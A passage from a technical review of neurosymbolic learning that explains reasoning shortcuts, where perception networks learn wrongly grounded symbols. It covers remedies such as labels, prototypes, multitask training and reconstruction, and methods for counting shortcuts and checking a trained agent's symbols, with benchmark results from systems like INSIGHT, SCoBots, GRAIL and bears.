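Learning the rules greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. (If one network reads both digits separately, the formula from the previous section gives 179 for the fixed rule, so their count may assume a different setup. The gap is huge either way.)

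They also trained several systems on the odd-or-even task. All numbers in the table are F1 scores, and guessing would score about 50. The score for rules measures how well the learned program answers when it receives the true digits.

| System | Outputs | Symbols | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, fixed rule | 99 | 43 | given |
| DeepProbLog variant, learned rule | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 52 |
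| Concept bottleneck without symbol labels | 90 | 9 | 54 |

The fixed rule did not prevent ordinary reasoning shortcuts, but the reader would know that the rule was right. Learned rules can also be right when the task has no joint shortcuts. When the task was to give the sum itself, which has none, the concept bottleneck and Deep Symbolic Learning both recovered the rules perfectly and scored at least 98 on symbols.

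The bottleneck also behaved much as expected from the subtraction example. After training on the three kinds of pairs, it scored 99 on new pairs of those kinds and 1 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling every digit in training raised the score on the even-odd pairs only to 40, because the labels correct the symbols but not the rule.

### Extracting rules after training

Neural DNF-MT is a system that learns rules in a form that people can later turn into a logic program. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, build it from artificial neurons that can act as "and" or "or". Each input is between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and the neuron calculates

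output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

A neuron computes "and" when δ is 1 and "or" when δ is −1. An "and" neuron with two inputs, each with a weight of 6, has β = −6. Its weighted inputs plus β add up to 6 if both inputs are true and −6 if only one is, so the output is close to 1 only when both are true. One layer of "and" neurons feeds a layer of "or" neurons, which choose the action. The absolute value of δ rises from 0.1 to 1 during training, because the system may fail to learn if the logic is strict from the start.

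To extract a program with definite actions, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that do not affect the agent's behaviour, set every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, remove unnecessary connections again, and write out the rules. If the agent must act partly at random, they set only the "and" layer's weights to these values and attach probabilities to the actions.

The rounding step can change what the agent does. In one failed case, any of three conditions could contribute to an action, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with the smallest weight was true, the neuron's sum was about −1.3, so the action stayed off. After rounding, all three weights were 6 and the sum was 6, which turned the action on. Another action was already on, so the program called for two actions at once.

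The losses varied by task:

- In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. The share of situations in which the agent's preferred move differed from a reference strategy rose from 20% to 28%.
- In a taxi game, the researchers couldn't train the system directly and had it imitate a trained neural network instead. After processing, it failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.
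- In a corridor with three doors, 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of those produced working logic programs.

The corridor agent also had a learned perception network, whose symbols had names like a_3. One extracted rule was to toggle a door if a_3 was true. The rule is easy to read but explains little unless the reader knows what a_3 stands for. Baugh and colleagues used an optimization procedure to define each symbol by a minimal set of raw observations, but they describe the result only as a possible set of definitions.

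### Symbolic world models

Some agents plan by trying out actions in a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. Its rules describe how the world changes, not what the agent should do. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) trained a perception network to turn images of a grid into symbols for the positions of the agent, walls and other objects. People supplied the complete rules in advance, so only perception was learned. Training used these rules and a few yes-or-no labels for each whole sequence, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

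The symbols were almost perfectly accurate, and predictions many steps ahead stayed accurate because the model applied exact rules to a correct starting state. A neural world model's predictions got worse with each step. When the researchers changed how a door worked, they replaced the rules without retraining the network, and the agent solved 94.9% of the test cases, compared with 7.2% for the neural model, which had no way to receive the new rules.

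These results depended on how the researchers softened the rules during training. The network learned the symbols when "and" was computed by multiplying two values, but failed with every amount of data tested when "and" took the smaller value instead. Soft if-then rules caused another problem. One rule states that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network could satisfy this rule by learning to recognise walls, or by failing to detect the agent anywhere, which made the "if" part false. Andreoni and colleagues therefore blocked the gradients that would have changed the "if" part.

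Other systems learn the rules of the world as well. In a toy example by Graf and Emami, a logical neural network learned that a switch turns on the heating only on cold days, and that an unrelated property of the day had no effect. Andreoni and colleagues describe work by Xi and colleagues (2026), who learn the conditions and effects of actions when only the first and last symbolic states are known. But the symbols in that work are named in advance. Andreoni and colleagues also warn that giving their system less knowledge could introduce reasoning shortcuts.

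### The case for learning the program

Hand-written rules take work and can be wrong. Graf and Emami wrote an air-conditioning controller that cooled a building before electricity became expensive in the afternoon, then effectively switched off until the price fell. They tuned it for June and tested it on nine other months. It cost less overall than a soft tree or an ordinary neural network, but it did badly in cool months, probably because it cooled buildings that didn't need it. A person could easily add a rule against cooling in cold weather. Graf and Emami argue that such repairs become impractical as problems get more complicated, and that learned rules could adapt without them.

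A wrong program can also damage the symbols. Parisini and colleagues tested models whose second stage was too simple for the task and found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons. The first stage had compensated by encoding the missing relationships in the concepts. Their second stages were learned, but a fixed program can adapt even less.

Suppose, for example, that a network gave the air-conditioning program a symbol for whether an expensive period was coming, and that training rewarded low bills. On a cold day, the network could prevent the unnecessary cooling by falsely outputting the symbol for no expensive period. Correcting the symbol would then raise the bills.

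## Ways to tie the symbols to their intended meaning

Training a network on correct outputs alone is often not enough for it to learn which symbol stands for what. Researchers have tried many ways to supply the missing information, from labels for the correct symbols to training objectives that need no human input.

### Symbol labels

The most direct remedy is for people to label some training images with the correct symbol values. The training code then penalizes the network whenever its symbols differ from the labels. Renaming and collapse both cause such differences, so labels discourage every kind of wrong grounding in the cases they cover.

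Labels for some cases may not settle the others. Suppose people label driving scenes with only a pedestrian and scenes with only a red light, but none with both. Of the 27 maps that fit the stopping rule, three also fit these labels. One is correct, and the other two report a scene with both hazards as "pedestrian only" or "red light only". If the report is "red light only", an ambulance in an emergency would drive on despite the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols. The driving benchmark BDD-OIA has 21 symbols, which give about two million combinations.

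A trained network may still get the unlabelled combinations right, because what it learned about pedestrians in one scene often helps in another. People can also save effort by labelling the symbols that several trained networks predict differently.

Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual*, measured how accurately a perception network predicts object properties when few of its training images are labelled. Their network, D-OCB, splits an image into objects and predicts each object's properties. They train it before connecting it to any program. One test used CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated training images of simple solids that differ in size, shape, colour and material. With labels for 1% of the images, D-OCB got 77.1% of these properties right on average, and with labels for 15% it got 93.8%.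 Colour was the hardest, rising from 36.7% to 84.6%. A program that looks for a large red metal cube needs all four properties to be right. If errors in the four were independent, the network trained with 15% of the images labelled would describe about 77% of objects without a mistake.

Labels made less difference on photographs of skin lesions, where average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 73.4%. The symbols included the patient's age and sex, which a picture of a lesion may not reveal however many labels are used.

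Tiwari and colleagues also used training scenes with misleading correlations, such as certain shapes appearing mostly in certain colours, and test scenes without them. A neural network trained end to end scored 100% in training but 70.3% in the test. D-OCB, given 5% of the labels and connected to a separate system that learns rules, scored 98.2% in training and 97.0% in the test. With 1% of the labels (90 images), its test score averaged 71.2% and varied widely between runs.

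### Prototypes from a few examples

Prototypes need far fewer labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the training code averages the lists for a few labelled examples of each symbol value to get that value's *prototype*. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the more probable the prototype's value becomes. The network is also trained to place the labelled examples close to the right prototypes.

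Marconato and colleagues report a guarantee by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) that if the images of each concept form a separate cluster, one labelled example per concept removes as many definite shortcuts as labelling everything would. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition. Street scenes probably don't, because a pedestrian may fill only a small part of an image, and two images can look alike mainly because of the weather or the buildings. If the images cluster by these other features, the prototypes can't separate the concepts.

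### Several tasks that share symbols

Another remedy is to train one perception network on several tasks. Its symbols must then give the right output for every task's program, which rules out mappings from inputs to symbols that work for only some of the programs.

The choice of tasks affects how many maps fit the training data. In the earlier digit example, the data paired a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5, which left 60 possible maps. Suppose the network must also output whether the first digit is greater than the second, which is false for 4 and 5 and true for 3 and 2. Five ordered pairs of digits now fit the first example and three fit the second, so 15 maps remain. One of the wrong maps that remain turns 2 into 1, 3 into 4, 4 into 3 and 5 into 6.

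The product is more informative than the comparison. Only 4 and 5 add up to 9 and multiply to 20, and only 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply to 6. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the sum and the product leave only the correct map, but these two examples leave four, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding the comparison would settle the order and leave only the correct map. So would adding a pair that shares a digit with each example, such as 5 and 3, with the sum 8 and the product 15. Overlapping pairs may explain why networks trained on sums and products in the 2023 experiments learned the right digits.

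Training on several tasks requires an answer to each task for every training example, and it may be hard to find a natural second task that removes the ambiguity. In a simulator, adding tasks can take almost no extra work. The grid agent's changing goals served as extra tasks of this kind.

### Extra rules

People can also add rules to the program, for example that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light will break this rule when a scene contains both a pedestrian and a green light.

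This works only if the network reports the green light correctly. Suppose the car may go only when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The network could report the scene as "red light" and "no green light", which satisfies every rule and still stops the car. By the counting formula, the extra rule reduces the number of maps for an unrestricted network from 16,807 to 3,125, which removes most of the ambiguity but still leaves a lot. Other tasks have no rule to add, such as addition, whose rules can't be changed to make the digits easier to identify.

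Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested the effect of adding rules and matching examples. Their networks had to learn the digits 0 to 4 from images of the equations 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Two wrong readings of the digits also fit these equations, one of which takes 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Their method and an existing one, NeurASP, both got 41.1% of the test digits right. That is the share of 0s and 1s in the standard test images, so the networks had probably learned those two digits and misread the rest. After the researchers added 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, both methods scored over 99%.

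In theory, adding 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, because it forces the network to read 2 correctly and the original equations then determine 3 and 4. With only that equation added, NeurASP reached 97.4%, but Takemura and Inoue's method reached 68.3%. Training can therefore produce wrong symbols even when no shortcut fits the data.

Other methods hardly improved. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, about what a network would score by labeling every image 0. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%, which shortcuts are unlikely to explain. Any network that fits 0 + 0 = 0 must classify 0s correctly, so this one had not learned even the training equations.

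A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never meeting its condition, as in the earlier example about walls. In another test, Takemura and Inoue removed the label from every 6 and instead gave the networks the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Networks trained with DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss almost never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the rule almost never applied and they recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3% of them, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%.

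### Reading each object separately

If an image contains several independent objects, designers can make the network read them one at a time. This prevents it from swapping the two digits in a sum or letting one object affect another's symbols. It also reduces the number of labels needed. Ten labelled digits, one of each kind, can cover all 100 pairs, because the network reads a 4 the same way whatever digit is next to it.

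A consistent renaming of the symbols is still possible, as in the XOR task. The designers also need to separate the objects. That is easy when each digit has its own image, but a road scene needs boxes around the cars, lights and people. People or a detector must draw these boxes, and the network never receives an object that the detector misses.

### Reconstruction, entropy and contrast

The cheapest remedies add no information about what the symbols should be called. They mostly work against collapse.

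*Reconstruction* requires a decoder to redraw the image from the symbols. In the earlier digit example, this prevents the system from merging digits but not from renaming them. The decoder adds computation to training, and it works well only if each symbol corresponds to something distinct in the image. Most of the detail in a street photograph has nothing to do with the symbols. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for such scenes unless the system also receives boxes or outlines for the objects.

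Reconstruction can make a small set of labels more useful. In the CLEVR test with 1% of the labels, a version of the network without a variational autoencoder scored 56.9%, and a version with a standard autoencoder scored 75.3%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the gain to the reconstruction loss.

An *entropy* objective encourages the network to use all the symbol settings about equally often across a batch of images, which discourages it from giving everything the same symbol. It is easy to add, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and renaming the symbols leaves the entropy unchanged. It could also cause errors when the true frequencies are uneven. If only one scene in 20 has a pedestrian, a strong entropy term would favour reporting pedestrians much more often.

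*Contrastive learning* makes altered copies of an image, for example by shifting or slightly rotating it, and trains the network to give the copies the same symbols and other images different ones. The designer has to choose alterations that preserve the meaning, since a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. Some of the other images will show the same digit as the original, so the objective can push the network to give different symbols to images that mean the same thing.

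These methods can still be useful alongside labels, because a few labelled images can repair a renaming but not a collapse. However, *smoothing*, which stops the network from becoming too confident, conflicts with labels and reconstruction because both require definite symbols.

### Gaps in the evidence

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies on four groups of tasks. Kandinsky tasks are logic puzzles made of simple shapes. In the table, "yes" means a remedy prevented all shortcuts, "no" means it did not, and a dash means it has not been tested.

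| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Kandinsky | CLEVR | Driving (BDD-OIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol labels | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Several tasks | yes | – | – | – |
| Extra rules | – | – | – | – |
| Abductive pseudo-labels | yes | – | – | no |
| Separate objects | – | no | – | – |
| Reconstruction | yes | – | – | – |
| Entropy | – | – | – | no |
| Contrastive learning | – | – | – | – |
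| Smoothing | – | – | – | – |

Only 14 of the 40 cells have a result, and most of the successes are on digits or artificial shapes. On real driving scenes, all four remedies with a result failed. However, a remedy gets a "no" whether it removes most shortcuts or none. The images are also so hard to read that better grounding alone would not have made the symbols reliable.

The entry for reconstruction on arithmetic is "yes", although the same overview gives a renaming of the digits that reconstruction does not rule out, so the "yes" presumably holds only for particular data sets. The entry for separate processing on arithmetic is a dash, but separate processing eliminated shortcuts on the full addition task in the 2023 experiments described earlier.

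### INSIGHT: labels from a vision model

Agents usually combine several remedies. INSIGHT, described by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, gets its symbol labels from existing vision models instead of people. The symbols are the coordinates of objects in Atari games. Training has four steps:

1. Neural agents that can already play the game produce about 10,000 frames.
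2. A vision model called FastSAM outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and a tracking model follows them through the frames in between.
3. A small perception network learns from these results to predict whether each object is present, where it is and how large it is.
4. A neural policy plays the game using the perception network's internal features, while a set of short equations learns to choose the same actions from the coordinates alone. Rewards now adjust the perception network too, and the vision models' boxes continue to serve as labels.

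The small network makes step 4 practical. INSIGHT takes 2 milliseconds per game state, compared with 50 for an agent that uses SPACE, an older object-finding network. INSIGHT's equations are learned, unlike the grid agent's planner, but the labels keep the coordinates from drifting away from their intended meaning to fit the equations.

Luo and colleagues compared the full system with a version that froze the perception network after step 3. The table gives the average coordinate error as a percentage of the screen's width or height. "Relevant" objects are those that matter to the equations.

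| Game | All objects: frozen | All objects: refined | Relevant objects: frozen | Relevant objects: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

Training with rewards reduced the error for relevant objects in all five games, while the error across all objects rose slightly in three. This is consistent with reward improving only the symbols that affect the score. Part of the gain could also come from the equations, which learn alongside the perception network and may come to rely on objects it already locates well. Errors remain large in some games. In Freeway, a typical coordinate is off by about 15% of the screen.

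INSIGHT nevertheless played about as well as a purely neural agent in all nine games tested. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it succeeded in 63% of attempts after five million steps, while the neural agent succeeded in 49%. So agents can perform well even when their coordinates are only roughly right.

### SCoBots: objects without labels

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) tried to learn to find objects without labels. They built a version of SCoBots, agents that find objects, compute relations such as distance and speed, and then choose an action. Earlier SCoBots received the true objects from the simulator.

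The new version finds objects with SPACE, which learns to redraw each frame from a background and a set of separate objects. Two more training terms use motion to locate the objects and encourage each object's code to stay similar between frames. A clustering algorithm then sorts the codes into types. The method combines reconstruction, separate objects and a form of contrastive learning.

It worked well enough in Pong, although the network often missed the ball. With its best set of rules, the agent that had to find its own objects scored 14.4 out of 21, compared with 15.0 for rules given the true objects. In three other configurations, it lost more points than it won. In Boxing, its best rules scored 51.8 out of 100, while rules given the true objects scored up to 91.2.

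Skiing shows how this approach can fail. On average the system correctly identified about four of every five objects, but it classified many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a policy for this game, partly because its rewards come late. A policy that used these symbols would often have received the wrong position for the skier. Trees and skiers presumably looked similar enough for their codes to fall into the same cluster, and the training provided no signal that the difference mattered.

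### SymDQN: three given axioms

*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) uses rules to identify the objects in a version of Garnelo and colleagues' game of collecting crosses and avoiding circles. This version has a five-by-five grid and includes squares, which are worth nothing. The code cuts each image into 25 patches, and a network gives each patch one of five labels. Three axioms guide the network's training: every shape has a label, no shape has two labels, and different shapes have different labels.

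The axioms rule out collapse, but they don't determine which label means which shape. Five labels can be matched one-to-one with five kinds of patch in 5! = 120 ways, and all of them satisfy the axioms. The system therefore uses other knowledge to identify the shapes. The agent is the only shape that always appears exactly once, so the system finds it by counting. A second network learns how much reward follows each label, which distinguishes crosses from circles. Squares and empty cells both bring no reward, so reward alone doesn't distinguish their labels.

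The best version blocked moves whose predicted rewards were much lower than that of the best available move. It scored 71% of the maximum, compared with 64% for an ordinary neural agent, and by the end of training it collected no circles. Amador and Gierasimczuk do not report how accurately the network recognised shapes, but avoiding every circle would be difficult if the network often confused circles with other shapes.

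A fourth axiom required the agent to value an action more highly the greater its immediate reward. With this axiom and no filter, the score fell to 53%, perhaps because the agent would no longer cross a line of circles to reach many crosses. The method also relies on the neat grid. Marconato and colleagues attribute the absence of shortcuts in such agents to remedies designed for this game, including the division into patches.

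### GRAIL: learning what "left of" means

Some symbols describe a relation between objects, and the right definition can depend on the game. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the agent should walk right to reach a ladder only if it is left of the ladder and on the same platform. In Seaquest, the agent can swim up and down, so "left of" a diver doesn't need a condition about being on the same level.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) learns the definitions of relations between objects. Each relation is a small network that receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a value from 0 to 1. A language model writes a short piece of code that expresses the relation's ordinary meaning, and this code serves as a template. The training code compares the network's output with the template's at 49 × 49 positions and adds a penalty for the differences. In some runs,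 the penalty shrinks during training, so the template guides the network early on and reward has more influence later.

The table shows average scores in simplified versions of the games, with no enemies. Higher is better, including for the negative scores in Skiing.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| Template only (Claude) | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
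| Reward and template (GRAIL with Claude) | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

Combining the two sources gave a large benefit only in Kangaroo, where neither was enough by itself and the combination came close to the 3,683 scored with expert-written definitions. In the other two games, reward alone did nearly as well as GRAIL.

The agent improved as its relations moved away from the templates, which suggests that it needed to learn conditions such as being on the same platform. But this also makes the names less reliable, because "left of ladder" in a rule now means something narrower than usual. Some groundings were wrong. The network sometimes activated "left of ladder" for a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" was biased toward the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. These errors typically appeared when the penalty for leaving the template was too weak.

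In the full games, the agents with the highest scores did not always do what their designers wanted. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored highest but reached the goal 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the agent using expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent using expert definitions scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game.

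GRAIL also does not address much of the grounding problem. It gets the objects' positions from the game's memory rather than from the images, and a language model writes the rules and chooses which relations they use. GRAIL learns only the meaning of each relation.

### Foundation models as the source of symbols

*Foundation models* are large networks trained on broad collections of data, such as images with captions. They could label images for a smaller network, as FastSAM did for INSIGHT, or act as the perception network themselves. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why this training should help with grounding. Captions often name the things in an image, so they work like a huge set of rough symbol labels. Matching many different captions also resembles training on many tasks at once, and a model that confused red with round would match many of them badly.

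Pretraining can help even without captions. D-OCB's scores on CLEVR came from a version built on DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. Replacing DINOv2 with an ordinary convolutional network lowered the average score most when labels were scarce, from 77.1% to 63.8% with 1% of the labels and from 93.8% to 90.1% with 15%.

But a smaller network can inherit a foundation model's mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite studies by Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025), which found that models that process both images and text can fail to recognise some basic visual concepts. If a labelling model regularly misses pedestrians at night, a network trained on its labels will probably miss them too, and testing the network against the same labels won't reveal the problem.

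Stein and colleagues (2025) found a related failure, which they call *symbol hallucinations*, when language models produce both the symbols and the program. The models sometimes invented symbols that did not match the input but still reached the right answer. These hallucinations resemble reasoning shortcuts, but they don't come from the ambiguity of a fixed program, so the counting formula doesn't apply to them directly.

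All three studies date from 2025, so their results may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026. GRAIL's templates also came from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Better recognition would reduce labelling errors, but the labelling model also needs the program's definition of each symbol. If the model judged left and right perfectly in the everyday sense, the kangaroo would still head towards a ladder on the wrong platform.

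## Checking the symbols of a trained agent

None of the remedies guarantees correct symbols on realistic images, so anyone who relies on an agent's symbols has to check them. An inspector can do some checks before training, using only the program and a list of the situations the training data will cover.

### Counting shortcuts before training

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes countrss, a tool that counts the maps from true symbols to learned ones that give correct outputs. It takes the program, written as a logical formula, and the combinations of symbol values that occur in the training data. The tool creates a true-or-false variable for each possible link, such as "the network reads a 2 as a 4". It requires each true symbol to have exactly one reading and each training case to have the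 right output. Each assignment of the variables that meets these conditions is one map.

A model counter is software that finds the number of solutions without listing them all. For larger tasks, countrss can use an approximate counter, which typically adds random conditions that each remove about half the solutions, counts the few that remain, and multiplies to estimate the total. A result of 1 means that only the correct map fits. The method relies on the assumption that each image has exactly one correct setting and that the program returns exactly one output for each setting.

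Whether the symbols can be interpreted also depends on how the network reads the image. One test used three bits, with all eight combinations in the training data. The program computed either their AND, which is 1 only if all three bits are 1, or their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are. countrss found 6 maps for AND and 24 for XOR. These counts are consistent with each learned bit depending on a different true bit. Under that assumption, the network can put the bits in any of 6 orders, and for XOR it can also flip any two of them without changing the answer.

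The table compares these results with two other assumptions, using the counting formula of Marconato and colleagues. All the totals include the correct map.

| How the network reads the image | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole, with any map possible | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| Each learned bit depends on a different true bit | 6 | 24 |
| One shared network reads each bit in its own place | 1 | 1 |

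AND is the more ambiguous task in the first row but the less ambiguous in the second. An inspector who assumes the network processes objects separately, when it takes the whole scene as input, could certify a task that has hundreds of thousands of shortcuts.

The number of maps also depends on the list of training cases. With one example instead of eight, Bortolotti and colleagues found 192 maps for XOR. For AND, they found 48 when the example's answer was 1 and 336 when it was 0. An agent's list should contain only the situations it meets in training.

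### Certifying that there are no shortcuts

Finding a second map that fits is enough to show that a task is ambiguous. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* looks for one with answer-set programming, in which a person writes down conditions and a solver searches for everything that satisfies them. The inspector supplies the rules of the task, the possible symbol values and the intended map. The procedure first checks that the intended map obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the program or the data must contain a mistake. The procedure then excludes the intended map and searches for another. If the search finishes without finding one, the intended map is the only one that fits.

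The procedure gives each kind of object the same reading wherever it appears, so the certificate applies only to networks that read each object separately. By default, the procedure considers only one-to-one maps, so it misses every collapse, where different kinds of object get the same symbol. For example, Takemura and Inoue started from four equations, including 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The default search finds no shortcuts for these equations, but without the one-to-one condition it finds the two wrong readings, both of which merge digits. An inspector should therefore run the search without that condition.

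The search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. On the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts even though it considered only one-to-one maps. The full data set may allow fewer shortcuts, because the researchers used only a few made-up cases and adding cases can only remove maps. A companion procedure removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time. On BDD-OIA it had to fix the meanings of all 21 symbols, which amounts to writing out the whole map by hand.

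In other tasks, the list of maps that fit the training data can show which labels to collect. If the data contain only 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight one-to-one maps fit. Labelling a 0 leaves two of them, and then labelling a 1 leaves only the correct one.

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so no known method does either quickly for every task. Even a proof that a task has no shortcuts applies only to networks that fit the training data perfectly, so the inspector still has to examine the trained network.

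### Comparing the symbols with labels

The most direct check after training is to label some images and compare the labels with the network's symbols. If a symbol is correct on all of 300 randomly chosen images, its error rate on such images is very likely below 1%. Rare combinations may not appear in a random sample, so the inspector should look for them on purpose.

Unlike an accuracy figure, a confusion matrix shows what kind of error the network makes, as it did for the Minecraft agent. In the example below, which has 100 driving scenes of each type, the network reports every hazard as a red light on its own.

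| True scene | Reported clear | Reported pedestrian only | Reported red light only | Reported both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Bortolotti and colleagues summarize such a matrix with a *collapse score*,

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of possible reports and p is the number that the network ever makes. Here the network makes two of the four reports, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The score treats a report as used even if it occurs only once. If the network had reported "pedestrian only" for a single image, the score would have dropped to 0.25, although almost nothing had changed.

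Suppose another network swaps "pedestrian only" with "red light only" and gets the other two scene types right. Like the merging network, it always stops the car when it should and identifies half the scenes correctly. But it uses all four reports, so its collapse score is 0. The score therefore can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

The collapse score can miss wrong symbols in real networks in the same way. In one experiment, DeepProbLog learned the XOR of four bits from images, with a separate network for each position. It got 99% of the answers but only 51% of the bits right, with a collapse score of 0.01. Flipping the bits at an even number of positions leaves the answer unchanged. Of the eight ways to do this (counting no flips), six flip exactly two positions, which makes half the bits wrong. Bit accuracy varied little between training runs, so most runs had probably learned one of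 these six.

On simulated driving scenes, by contrast, DeepProbLog had a collapse score of 0.86. Its F1 scores were 0.80 for actions and 0.49 for symbols.

### Renaming symbols after training

If the confusion matrix shows a clean swap, an engineer can correct it without retraining. Suppose the network has learned a one-to-one map α that preserves every action. The engineer inserts the inverse map, α⁻¹, between the network and the program. When the true setting is g, the program now receives α⁻¹(α(g)) = g and returns ρ(g), the same action as before. The agent behaves as it did in training, but its symbols now have their intended meanings, so a new program can use them.

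The engineer must correct the values themselves. If they change only the names in the agent's logs, an ambulance program connected to the same network will still receive the value for a red light in its pedestrian input.

Renaming cannot repair a collapse. In the example above, the best renaming would raise the swapping network's accuracy from 50% to 100%, but the merging network would stay at 50% under any choice of names. Comparing accuracy before and after the best renaming is therefore a useful test, as long as the inspector reports both figures, because the second alone would not show that the agent's own symbols were wrong.

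The inspector should choose names for the symbols using one set of labelled images and test them on another. Otherwise, some renaming may fit by luck when there are many symbols and few labels. The test images should also cover different conditions, because a network might swap two symbols only in images taken at night.

The more freedom an inspector has in matching symbols to labels, the less the inspector can learn about the agent from a good match. In the cart-pole experiment, for example, Penkov and Ramamoorthy rotated and scaled the outputs before comparing them with position and angle, so the good fit is weak evidence about the numbers the program received.

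### Comparing networks without labels

Without labels, an inspector can train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. If the task does not determine what a symbol means, the networks may learn different meanings for it. But agreement is weak evidence that they learned the right meaning, because networks with the same design may all learn the same wrong one.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore train the networks to differ in the symbols they predict. Their method, bears, trains one network after another. Each must give correct outputs, but its training objective also favours symbol probabilities that differ from the group's average and discourages overconfidence. The final prediction averages all the networks, so it should stay confident about symbols that the task determines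 and become uncertain about ambiguous ones.

The measure of success was *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. A network that is 90% confident but right 40% of the time has a gap of 0.5. On the task with the four equations above, bears reduced the error for DeepProbLog's symbols from 0.69 to 0.37. An ordinary ensemble, which is also trained to make its networks differ but ignores the program's rules, reduced it only to 0.64. With Logic Tensor Networks, the ordinary ensemble reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.69, and bears reduced it to 0.36. So training several networks and comparing them in the usual way would have missed most of the ambiguity.

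On real driving scenes, bears lowered the error from 0.84 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary ensemble. An error of 0.58 is still large, so many wrong symbols would have looked trustworthy.

bears usually needs 5 to 10 networks, and the training time grows with the number. It makes the symbols less confident but hardly more accurate. Its main practical use may be to decide which images people should label. On puzzles made of coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues had the system ask for labels where it was least certain. Symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests, whereas it levelled off at about 75% when the choice was random or came from a single network's uncertainty.

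### Why one network rarely expresses the doubt

A single network could in theory express the same uncertainty, but most of these networks can't, because they predict each symbol independently, as in the earlier driving example. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that common training objectives push such networks towards overconfidence. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks cannot express uncertainty over some combinations of symbols.

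XOR is the simplest example. Suppose two pictures show a 0 and a 1, and the network is given only their XOR, which is 1. The digits could be (0, 1) or (1, 0), so an ideal network would give each of these pairs a probability of 0.5. A network that predicts the digits independently can represent uncertainty about each digit only by giving 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each. All four pairs then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, including the impossible pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct XOR gets a total probability of only 0.5.

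More generally, if the first digit is 1 with probability p and the second with probability q, the probability that the XOR is 1 is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

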